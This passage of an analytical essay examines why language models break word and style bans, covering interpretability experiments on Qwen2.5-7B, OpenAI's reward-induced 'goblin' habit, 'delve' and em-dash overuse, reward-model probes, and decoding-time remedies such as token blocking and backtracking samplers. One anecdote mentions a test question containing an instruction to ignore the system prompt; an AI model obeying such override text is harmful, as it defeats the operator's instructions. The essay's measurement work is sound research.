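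One of those errors was that the first version calculated intervals as if all 40,000 samples were independent, although they came in groups of sixteen from the same prompt. For the top row, this would give an interval of less than one percentage point either side of the average. The corrected interval, which allows for the grouping, is more than three times as wide.

The task also makes the ban unusually hard to obey. If the prompt asks for the largest planet in the solar system and bans "Jupiter", no correct one-word answer remains. A model trained to answer correctly has to go against that training to obey the ban, whereas the landlady's model can just write "warm". Some of the violations may therefore reflect a conflict between the ban and the question, so the 44% probably doesn't predict results for stylistic words with easy substitutes.

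P₀ at a single position is less useful for a longer text. A tester can instead measure the share of outputs that contain the word without the ban, which serves much the same purpose and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The tester can then concentrate on prompts where the word is common, since the other prompts will mostly produce outputs that omit it with or without the ban.

### How the late layers carry the ban

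A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes text in layers. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention adds information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network adds what it computes from each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

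Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Rana used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into probabilities as if that layer were the last. The obvious word gained a noticeable probability only in the late layers, and failures and successes also diverged in those layers.

Rana measured how much the ban lowered the word's probability by subtracting the probability with the ban, P₁, from the probability without it, P₀. At equal pressure, this reduction was larger in successes than in failures, by an average of 67 percentage points across the 1,071 prompts whose banned word was a single token. Rana acknowledges that the definition of failure produces part of this gap, because a prompt counts as a failure only when the word appears, which generally requires P₁ to be high.

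For prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, failures and successes differed more in the last layer's feed-forward network than in its attention. The feed-forward network added 12.4 logits to the banned word in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. An extra 2.8 logits multiplies a word's odds against any rival by about sixteen if the rival's score stays the same.

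Such contributions are correlations, so Rana also tried activation patching, which means running the prompt with the ban but replacing the residual stream after one layer with the one from a run without the ban. Rana did this for 250 prompts, only at the position where the model was about to answer. Patching any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing, because information about the ban still reached later layers from other positions. In successes, patching raised the banned word's probability by 24 points at layer 26 and 38 points at layer 27. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 15 points, at layer 24.

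The figure for layer 27 is less informative than it looks. Nothing comes after the last layer, so replacing its output brings back the answer the model would have given without the ban. The earlier layers are better evidence, and they suggest that in failures the model's internal state favoured the banned word more with the ban than without it, as one would expect if naming a word made it more likely. But Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each pressure range, and only about a fifth of the patched failures came from the top range, compared with 70% of failures in the full dataset. The average effect might well differ in a sample that matched the dataset.

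Replacing only the attention output changed the probability by at most 10 percentage points. The difference seems to build up over several layers, so switching off any single component would not remove it.

### The priming hypothesis

Many people suspect that banning a word makes a language model more likely to use it, since the ban has to mention the word. This is the priming hypothesis. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) states that naming a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when told not to. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported a similar effect in people, finding that telling them not to think of a white bear could make them think of it more.

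Rana tested two possible signs of priming. The first was whether the model gave more attention to the banned word in the instruction than to the words "do not". It did in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. In the first version of the paper, Rana didn't compare failures with successes and attributed 87.5% of failures to priming. In the corrected version, Rana concludes that this attention pattern can't explain why bans fail.

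The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Of the roughly 410 prompts that showed an increase, about 41% failed, compared with 22% of the rest. Failure was therefore nearly twice as likely when the probability rose, though the model still obeyed most of the time. In the other 73% of failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. Priming, where the ban makes the word more likely, was the typical failure only at low pressure, where failures were rare.

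Even the 27% is uncertain as an estimate of priming. Failures have a high P₁ by definition, so increases should be somewhat more common among them even without priming. Very small increases also count, although rounding in the computation shifted probabilities by a median of 0.003. The comparison also did not include a prompt that banned a different word, so it is hard to tell whether an increase came from naming the word or from adding any prohibition.

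Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report stronger evidence for priming, or "ironic rebound", in open models from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They placed filler text of varying length after the ban, then measured the banned word's probability. Their main measure compares that probability with its average after the longest fillers, not with its probability without a ban. A positive result means the word was more likely soon after the ban than long after it. Any recent mention of a word could have this effect, and the ban may still have lowered the word's probability throughout. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse.

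A banned concept stays active inside a model in some sense. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers detected a banned concept more readily than one the prompt never mentioned, even when the model had kept the banned concept out of the text. This is unsurprising, because a model can't obey a ban without processing what it forbids. At the last position of the prompt, the banned concept's signal faded in the deeper layers, but the signal stayed high when the prompt mentioned the concept without banning it. Average attention to the banned words was slightly lower than for a plain mention, contrary to what the researchers had expected, although some attention heads showed the opposite.

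*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a more practical case from a document-writing system. The system's prompt named two kinds of bad opening sentence and gave an example of each, and 25 of the 26 remaining defects were of those two kinds. However, the developers had named those two because they were the ones left over after earlier fixes, so the result would be the same if naming them had done nothing.

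Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, for example by banning all cities instead of "Paris", but did not test this. The landlady could ask for a plain, factual tone and leave "cosy" out of the prompt. She could easily check whether that works better for a given model by adding it to the test as a third condition. It may make little difference for a word the model strongly favours, since priming seems to explain few failures.

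### Newer models and longer texts

Rana's single-author study covers one small, older model giving one-word answers. Larger models, or those trained differently, may not behave the same way. Reasoning before answering can also matter. Candussio and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B produced valid Taboo descriptions 97.4% of the time with reasoning and 72.2% without.

The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from Vasileva's August 2026 benchmark, which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models obeyed a ban on a single word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and 90% of the time on average across prompts with one to twelve constraints. Word bans were among the constraints least affected by the addition of others. Compliance with the single-word ban was still 87% with eight or more constraints, while the average for all kinds of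 constraint fell from 71% with one to 41% with eight.

These numbers are encouraging, but they don't contradict Rana's. The benchmark reports no runs without the ban, so we can't tell how often the models would have used the forbidden words if allowed. If most of those words had low semantic pressure, 98% would be unremarkable. The 90% may be slightly too low. When a model failed to mark where its answer began, the program searched the whole response, including any reasoning, and reasoning about a ban is quite likely to include the banned word.

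*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a pattern similar to semantic pressure outside one-word answers. Models writing code followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual approach, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. The study suggests that models' default solutions, such as their usual way of styling a web page, compete with the instruction much as an obvious word competes with a ban.

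A word ban is also harder to obey in a long document, because every paragraph is another chance to use the word. If each section has a 1% chance of containing it, independently of the others, about 40% of 50-section documents will contain it at least once. A tester should therefore count violations per document and per thousand words, and test at the length the product will produce. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested other constraints in very long outputs. In a 500-section task where 100 sections had to meet a special requirement, no model produced more than 40 sections that met it. A word ban is simpler because it applies to every section, so these results don't show how often models would break one at that length.

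*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied a deployed AI companion called Lita, whose developers' prompt forbade poetic language and named specific words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, in her replies to users than in texts she produced from a prompt without the ban. The second prompt asked for a narrative about herself, which may invite poetic language, so the ban may not account for the whole difference. The developers' prompt also forbade ellipses, but 13% of her replies still contained one. Sensory words that the prompt didn't name were about twice as common in her replies as in users' messages. If "cosy" is banned for its tone, a test should therefore also count words like "snug" and "toasty".

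## Tracing a habit of style to the training signal

If a model keeps using a word despite a ban, something in its training may be the cause. A developer who finds that cause can remove it, while a user can only reword the prompt. In April 2026, OpenAI described how it had searched for the cause of its models' habit of comparing things to goblins. Its staff counted the comparisons by model version and by setting, and compared the rewards for outputs with and without them. They then tracked the comparisons during training in answers that earned no reward for them, and searched the fine-tuning data.

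### Counting by version and setting

The first count should be a rate, per response or per thousand words, because otherwise a growing number of users looks like a growing habit. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked that the check for verbal tics include both words. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It doesn't give the rates, and it says that the use of "goblin" didn't look especially alarming at the time.

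Splitting the count by setting was more useful. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy came with standing instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. After the launch of GPT-5.4, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78.

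The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere. Since this counts mentions, a few answers that repeat the word many times could inflate it. People who pick a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Still, the gap is large enough to make Nerdy the first place for a developer to look, although the remaining third of the mentions came from responses that didn't use it.

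### Comparing rewards on the same task

Differences in what people ask disappear if the comparison stays within one task. During reinforcement learning the model answers each prompt several times, and some of those answers will contain the word. For each prompt x, the auditor calculates

uplift = average r(x, y with the word) − average r(x, y without the word),

and then averages over the prompts in a dataset. A positive uplift means that the reward pushes the model towards the word, or towards something that tends to come with it.

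OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help make such a comparison for "goblin" and "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets and the size of the uplift, neither of which OpenAI reports. A reward unrelated to goblins would still show a positive uplift in about half of the datasets by chance. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive, and such a reward would do at least that well about 1.3% of the time. That would be decent evidence that the reward favored goblins if it had been chosen for testing in advance. The evidence is weaker if the reward was singled out from many because of its result, since among twenty unrelated rewards there would be a nearly one in four chance that at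 least one did this well. With hundreds of datasets, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Even if answers containing "goblin" do score higher, the word itself may contribute little to the difference. Those answers are probably livelier throughout, and the reward may have favoured that. An auditor can check by changing only the word, say from "a little goblin in your config file" to "a little fault in your config file", and scoring both versions. If the scores hardly differ, penalising "goblin" would leave the incentive in place, and the model might well switch to another creature. Something like this seems to have happened, since OpenAI's later search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, which is a good reason to read some of the hits before filtering anything.

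### How the habit left its setting

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet OpenAI found that mentions of goblins in other answers rose almost in proportion as training went on. Proportional growth does not change the ratio between the two rates. With invented figures, if the Nerdy rate triples from 3% to 9%, the rate elsewhere triples from 0.04% to 0.12%. If the same held for the released models, most of the 78-fold gap came from something other than this reward. The Nerdy prompt itself is a likely source, since it asks for playful language, and OpenAI agrees that it explains part of the quirk.

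A verbal tic rewarded in the Nerdy setting can spread to other settings through the weights, which all prompts share. It can also spread through the data, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers contain a tic, the model produces it more often, and more of it gets into the examples. Fine-tuning on those examples then raises the tic's probability again, even without further reward.

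OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it used these words more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

The order of events fits the feedback loop well. But OpenAI says "many" without giving a rate, and doesn't compare the number with how often the words appear in ordinary text. It also doesn't report a training run that left out the reward or the examples and kept everything else the same. Without such a run, it's hard to tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the data and how much from rewards applied during its own training.

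### The ban in Codex's prompt

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins in Codex at once, and OpenAI banned the words there instead. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the ban appears in the system prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub with Codex's source code. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* quotes the ban, which names goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and covers all other animals and creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. The broad wording makes sense for a habit of style, because a model could replace one creature with another. The exception makes compliance harder to measure, because a program can detect the word "pigeon" but can't easily tell whether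 it was relevant.

OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the model followed the ban. It does include a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so anyone could run the same coding tasks with and without the ban and count the creature words. According to Mint, LMArena confirmed that GPT-5.5 used creature words more. That leaderboard gives its models no such instruction, which suggests that the model still had a habit to suppress, though in general chat and not in coding.

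In a post called *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, one user compared outputs with and without Codex's prompt, which contains the goblin ban, but on questions unrelated to code. Each of five GPT models answered each question ten times. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. Asked for a creature beginning with "G", GPT-5.4 never chose a goblin without the prompt but did so three times with it. That question included an instruction to ignore the system prompt, and a goblin is arguably relevant to it anyway. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, produced no goblins in either condition.

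Ten runs without a goblin can't rule out a rate as high as 26%, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. The post took the lack of goblins as evidence that the habit didn't come from reward training, but OpenAI later published reward training as the explanation. A count may find nothing unless it uses the kind of prompt where people noticed the habit.

### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

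Researchers outside a company can't see its rewards or fine-tuning data, but they can compare a model before and after the later stages of training and ask people which texts they prefer. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried both methods on the vocabulary of scientific abstracts.

Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason such as a new disease. They kept the 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts from summaries of human ones, among them "delves" and "underscores". These words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's versions, so imitation of ordinary text seems an unlikely cause. Juzek and Ward also found no support for the popular theory that the raters who judged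 ChatGPT's answers spoke varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, in which "delve" is common. However, the samples for most varieties had only about a million words each.

The model comparison used Llama 2, which Meta released as a plain text predictor and as a chat model with added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Juzek and Ward gave both models human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions, then calculated per-word entropy, which they interpreted as how unpredictable a text is for the model. The plain model's entropy was slightly higher for ChatGPT's abstracts than for the human ones (1.633 against 1.616), whereas the chat model's was clearly lower (0.886 against 1.051). The two models share an architecture, so the difference points to the later training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 21 words, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

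Their first preference experiment was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. After exclusions, the remaining 607 ratings slightly favoured the abstracts without the words (p = 0.174). This preference came from the pairs with "delve" in the opening sentence, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that their method was also flawed, because they had told ChatGPT to include words like "surpasses" whether or not the words fit the study, which can easily make an abstract worse.

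In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) repeated both parts with better materials. They had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

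The percentages in the paper are very large (8,343% for "nuanced"), but they are based on very small counts. Base produced about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences. "Radar" made the list because a few abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject. The figure for "underscore" is more reliable because the word appeared at most ten times in Base's text and more than 200 times in Instruct's. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base did, all but one were also more common in Instruct's text than in the human originals.

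In the new experiment, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords, without forcing any words in. They threw out abstracts that contained notorious words like "realm", then paired abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words Instruct favours and one with few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of whom were from Africa, and kept 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. Raters preferred the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, which was statistically significant (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

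I would put less weight on that than the paper does.

 That test treats every rating as independent, although each pair received about 135 of them and each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this grouping, but its reported z of 33.2 tests whether the preference differs from zero. The sensible comparison is with 50%. The same estimate and standard error then give

z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5,

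which is short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The pairs containing "nuanced" are also awkward for the hypothesis. Instruct's use of that word grew the most, yet people chose the abstracts containing it only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the wordier abstract in other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suspect that the word had started to stand out, as "delve" had.

A preference this slight could still matter if it is real. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.10. By the formula for the ideally trained model, this difference multiplies the odds of the wordier abstract by about 2.6 when β is 0.1, and by more than 100 when β is 0.02. Raters might therefore barely notice a preference that becomes obvious in the model's writing.

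None of this shows what happened inside a commercial model. Instruct differs from Base in instruction tuning and safety training as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward set the first two aside because nobody had linked them to overused words, but the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are a reason to keep considering them. The participants were also stand-ins for commercial raters, whose identities and instructions companies rarely disclose. A hurried rater may use an impressive word as a shortcut to judging quality, which is hard to reproduce ethically with decently paid volunteers.

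### The em dash

Users had long complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they told it to stop. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it would now stop if users told it to in their custom instructions, which apply to every chat. He didn't give a compliance rate or say what had changed.

The widest published test is *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), which covers twelve models from five providers. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics (three for Gemini 2.5 Pro), with and without an added instruction that asked for flowing prose and forbade markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, bold type and lists. The instruction didn't mention dashes, so GPT-4.1's rate of 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words under it is not evidence of disobedience.

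Freeburg tested an explicit ban on only four models.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 cut them by two thirds. It still used 6.97 per 1,000 words in essays of up to 5,000 words, more than the average of 3.23 in the eight published human essays that Freeburg counted. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of obedience, because it used plenty of em dashes by default. GPT-5.4 used none under the ban, but this is much weaker evidence of obedience because it used so few by default. A model can also replace em dashes with double hyphens or shorter dashes, so a tester should count those too. Freeburg reports checking for them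 in Llama's essays, which had no em dashes under any instruction.

Freeburg traces the em dash habit to markdown. Freeburg argues that models learn from huge amounts of text in which hyphens and rules mark boundaries, and that when a prompt forbids this formatting, the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg's own figures give this some support. Across the twelve models, the rates of em dashes and markdown in unconstrained essays have a correlation of about 0.6, although models from one developer share much of their training and hardly count as separate cases. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the theory less well, because forbidding markdown removed 98% of its em dashes, most of which should have remained. Freeburg attributes this to differences in later training, and concedes that a theory that can explain both outcomes is difficult to test.

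Models could have learned the habit from edited prose alone, without markdown. The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1 falls within the range of published writers. Freeburg cites the blogger Sean Goedecke, who points to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when the em dash was most popular. However, Llama 3.1 8B used only 0.49 per 1,000 words before any later training, which counts against both theories. That figure is based on four em dashes in 8,186 words from one small model, so it's weak evidence either way.

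The differences between developers are easier to explain by post-training than by pretraining. Llama's few em dashes disappeared in its instruction-tuned version, and OpenAI's rate fell from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Raters may reward em dashes because they like prose that sounds educated. Freeburg objects that semicolons also sound educated but are easier to suppress with instructions, though the experiments didn't count semicolons. Post-training probably determines how often a model uses em dashes, whichever texts it first learned them from. With a fully open model family like Olmo 3, researchers could count em dashes in the training data and in the model's output after each training stage.

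### Does the reward model read the prompt?

A developer can test the reward before a habit appears. To test a ban on the word "cosy", the developer writes two stove guides that are identical except that one uses "cosy" where the other uses "warm". The reward model scores both as responses to the landlady's request, first without the ban and then with it. If "cosy" leads by 1.0 both times, the ban has no effect on the score. If the lead shrinks to 0.3 with the ban, the ban affects the score, but training would still push towards breaking it. Training favours obeying the ban only if the lead turns negative, and this should hold across many pairs and many wordings of the ban.

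*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on preferences that the user never states. It starts with four answers to one prompt, each in a different style. A language model then writes a new prompt to suit each answer, and is told not to use labels such as "formal" or "concise". A reward model that scored style alone would rank the answers in the same order for all four new prompts, so its top-ranked answer would be right for only one of them.

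Researchers can find other biases in reward models by lengthening an answer or letting it drift off topic. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model make a good answer much longer, then shorten the result. The long and shortened versions had both been rewritten, so rewriting alone couldn't explain a difference in their scores. A third version was long and polite but drifted slightly from the question.

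An ordinary reward model with nine billion parameters scored 24.6% on the length comparison, so it apparently preferred the longer text about three times in four. When choosing between the long answer that stayed on topic and the long one that drifted, it was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The answers came from only 100 preference pairs on helpfulness, so each figure could be off by several percentage points.

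Lu and colleagues then tried to make the reward depend more on the prompt. Their method, CARP, treats a numerical summary of an answer as a sum of two parts,

answer = f(w) + g(z),

where w is what the prompt asks for and z is everything else, such as padding or flattery. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a summary of the prompt from the answer alone, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. What the four have in common is mostly the request, while their quirks tend to average out. If u is the summary of an answer and x that of its prompt, the reconstruction error is

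s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

with L and b learned in training. A low s means that the request is easy to recover from the answer. Adding k times the difference in s between the preferred and the rejected answer to the reward model's training comparison leads, in theory, to a final reward of

r_new = r_old − k · s.

An answer that strays from its prompt therefore loses reward. On the same tests, the nine-billion-parameter model now scored 48.0% for length, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference, and 64.2% for staying on topic. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy on the safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and Lu and colleagues note that a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic.

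CARP has a more basic difficulty with constraints on style, because it assumes that z is independent of the prompt, which is false when the prompt asks for a short or plain answer. A word ban is harder still. A guide without "cosy" looks the same whether or not anyone banned the word, so the decoder can't recover the ban from it. A guide that used the word might even score better, since the landlady's prompt contains it.

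## Keeping a word or style out at generation time

The landlady can't change the reward model behind her chat assistant, and neither can most developers who build on one. They can still reword the prompt, or check the finished text and have it rewritten. Two other remedies, changing the probabilities from which the program picks each token and altering the network's internal activations while it runs, need access that many providers don't give.

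### Saying what to write instead

Asking for a plain, factual guide instead of banning "cosy" should make the model less likely to use "cosy" and related words such as "snug" and "toasty". It doesn't guarantee that "cosy" will be left out, because the word can still appear in a factual guide.

Direct tests of this advice are hard to find, but *One Token Away from Collapse* tests it indirectly. Its eight constraints ban commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", five connectives such as "however", and two combinations of these. Only the list ban also tells the model what to produce: "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs." The table shows how much less comprehensive GPT-4o rated the constrained answers than unconstrained ones on 40 prompts.

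| | Commas banned | Commas and colons banned | Commas and lists banned, prose requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1% | 41.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 31.7% | 26.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.5% | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 71.1% | 51.0% |

Adding a colon ban to the comma ban made little difference or made things worse. Adding the list ban, which came with a request for prose, reduced the loss in all four models. One would expect another ban to increase the loss, so the request for prose probably helped, although the experiment didn't test it without the list ban.

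A positive instruction can also make answers less comprehensive. In the same study, asking for a strictly professional tone and no casual language reduced comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. Asking for plain language reduced it by 33% and 50%, though part of that was intended, because the instruction was to avoid jargon. If the landlady asks for a plain guide, she should check that it still covers the flue.

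### Blocking tokens

Blocking sets a token's probability to zero and rescales the others:

p_new(t) = p(t) / (1 − p(blocked)) for every token t that remains.

Suppose a teacher wants a hint about the capital of France that doesn't name it. She asks a model for the capital and blocks "Paris". With invented probabilities for the first word of the answer, the result is:

| First word | Before the block | After the block |
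|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0 |
| The | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Lyon | 0.04 | 0.40 |

"The" could begin a good hint, such as "The city on the Seine". But the block multiplies the probabilities of both remaining words by ten, so the wrong answer "Lyon" rises to 0.40. The block removes a word without giving the model the teacher's reason for banning it. If her prompt also asks for a hint that doesn't name the city, the model can give "The" a higher probability before the block is applied.

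The block also checks only the next token, so a model that has written "The capital is" may have only wrong cities left to choose from. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this problem in programs that force output into a format such as JSON. The alternative it describes is to exclude only whole texts that break the rule, which is the target Korbak and colleagues proposed for an absolute ban.

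Sampling from that target exactly is usually impractical for long texts, but for a short answer a program can generate complete answers and throw away any that contain "Paris". This would rarely produce a good hint, so the teacher has to change the prompt. If 19 in 20 answers beginning with "The" name Paris, good hints make up 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 of all answers and "Lyon" makes up 0.04. About 93% of the surviving answers would then say Lyon, and the program would need 23 attempts on average to get any surviving answer.

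Blocking requires either the model's weights or an interface that lets the caller adjust individual tokens. Some services let the caller add a number to a token's logit, and adding −100 practically rules the token out. Enforcing a format requires separate support, which in Lee and colleagues' tests was available only for JSON with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Enforcement can also sharply reduce performance. GPT-5.4 nano's score on a maths test fell by 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML, and by 59.4 points when the researchers also enforced the format.

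Even a single word is hard to block by listing its tokens. "Cosy" with a capital and "cosy" after a space are usually different tokens, and a model can still assemble a blocked word from smaller pieces. Many words have no token of their own. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" then blocks every other word that starts with that token. The paper also cites a 2023 study of machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings and related word forms. Adding these variants to the list helps, but no list of tokens covers every way of expressing the same idea.

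Paech and colleagues' sampler waits until the whole banned word or phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again:

p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s),

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. In their example, someone requests an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The word has probability 0.99 and the runner-up, "mural", has 0.0005. With s = 0.2 the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler discards any token with less than a tenth of the leader's probability, so "mural" drops out and "tapestry" stays. With s = 1 "mural" would win, and the essay would be about the wrong thing. The same sampler can search for sentence patterns, and it removed every "not X, but Y" construction from one small model's output.

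In tests on stories by Gemma 3 12B with 8,000 banned patterns, ordinary token blocking cut the writing score, as judged by GPT-5, from 68 to 28 out of 100. The sampler removed all the patterns without lowering the score. Its backtracking made generation 69% slower with 1,000 patterns and 96% slower with 8,000, though a ban on one word would slow it far less. The version for hosted models works only if the interface returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

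### Suppressing a concept inside the network

A person with the model's weights can also try to weaken the concept behind a word. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into a small number of active "features", each ideally standing for one concept. Candussio and colleagues used one Google had already trained for Gemma 3 4B.

For each forbidden word, they gave the model the Italian sentence "The forbidden word is …" and picked the feature that responded most strongly to the word at layer 29 of 34. During generation they then changed the residual stream h at every step:

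h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · d,

where d is the average direction of the chosen features and α sets the strength and sign of the push, here away from them. Because the change scales with the length of h, it has the same relative size at each step.

The method depends on finding a feature that affects what the model writes. A feature can respond reliably to a word and still have little influence on whether the model uses it. Averaging the directions for five words also weakens the push against each one.

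### Three remedies in one game

Candussio and colleagues compared the remedies on 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. Each card has a target word and a list of forbidden words, and the models had up to 30 words to describe the target. One kind of blocking ruled out tokens in advance, based on the stems of the forbidden words. The other let the model finish each word and backtracked if its stem was forbidden. The table gives the share of descriptions that contained a forbidden word or a word related to one.

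| | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 64.4% | 70.1% | 63.4% |
| Ban in the prompt | 7.2% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backtracking | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Internal suppression | 43.3% | not tested | not tested |

Internal suppression did far worse than asking the model to avoid the forbidden words, but the prompt used with suppression never mentioned those words. Suppression might do better alongside an instruction, which the study didn't test. The models also always picked the most likely token, unlike most chat products.

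The prompt didn't tell the models to avoid the target word itself, a rule that anyone who knows the game would take for granted. GPT-OSS with reasoning used the target word in 2.1% of descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words, 7.7% when tokens were blocked in advance, and 12.4% with backtracking. Like "Lyon", the target was often one of the likely words that remained after the forbidden ones were blocked. If using the target word and leaving an answer unfinished, which happened a few times, both count as failures, listing the forbidden words in the prompt worked better for this model than either kind of blocking, with 97.4% valid descriptions against 92.3% for blocking in advance and 87.1% for backtracking. For Gemma, blocking still did better.

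Blocking in advance also blocked many permitted words, an average of 469 tokens per card. One card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria". The program treated "per" and "la", Italian for "for" and "the", as forbidden words and blocked 2,171 tokens, some of them from unrelated words like "larghezza" (width).

To see whether the descriptions still conveyed the target, the researchers asked eight people to guess it from them. The guesses were right 38.1% of the time with blocking (24 of 63), 31.0% with internal suppression (9 of 29) and 23.4% with the ban in the prompt (15 of 64). Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model under instruction writes too cautiously, while blocking forces it into precise paraphrases. They may be right, but a gap as large as the one between blocking and prompting would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the scores include descriptions that gave away the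 target, which blocking made more common.

The descriptions were poor by human standards under every remedy. People guessed 85% of the targets from other people's written descriptions. With internal suppression, 45% of the descriptions the guessers saw strayed into another language. Internal suppression also produced a description of semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin.

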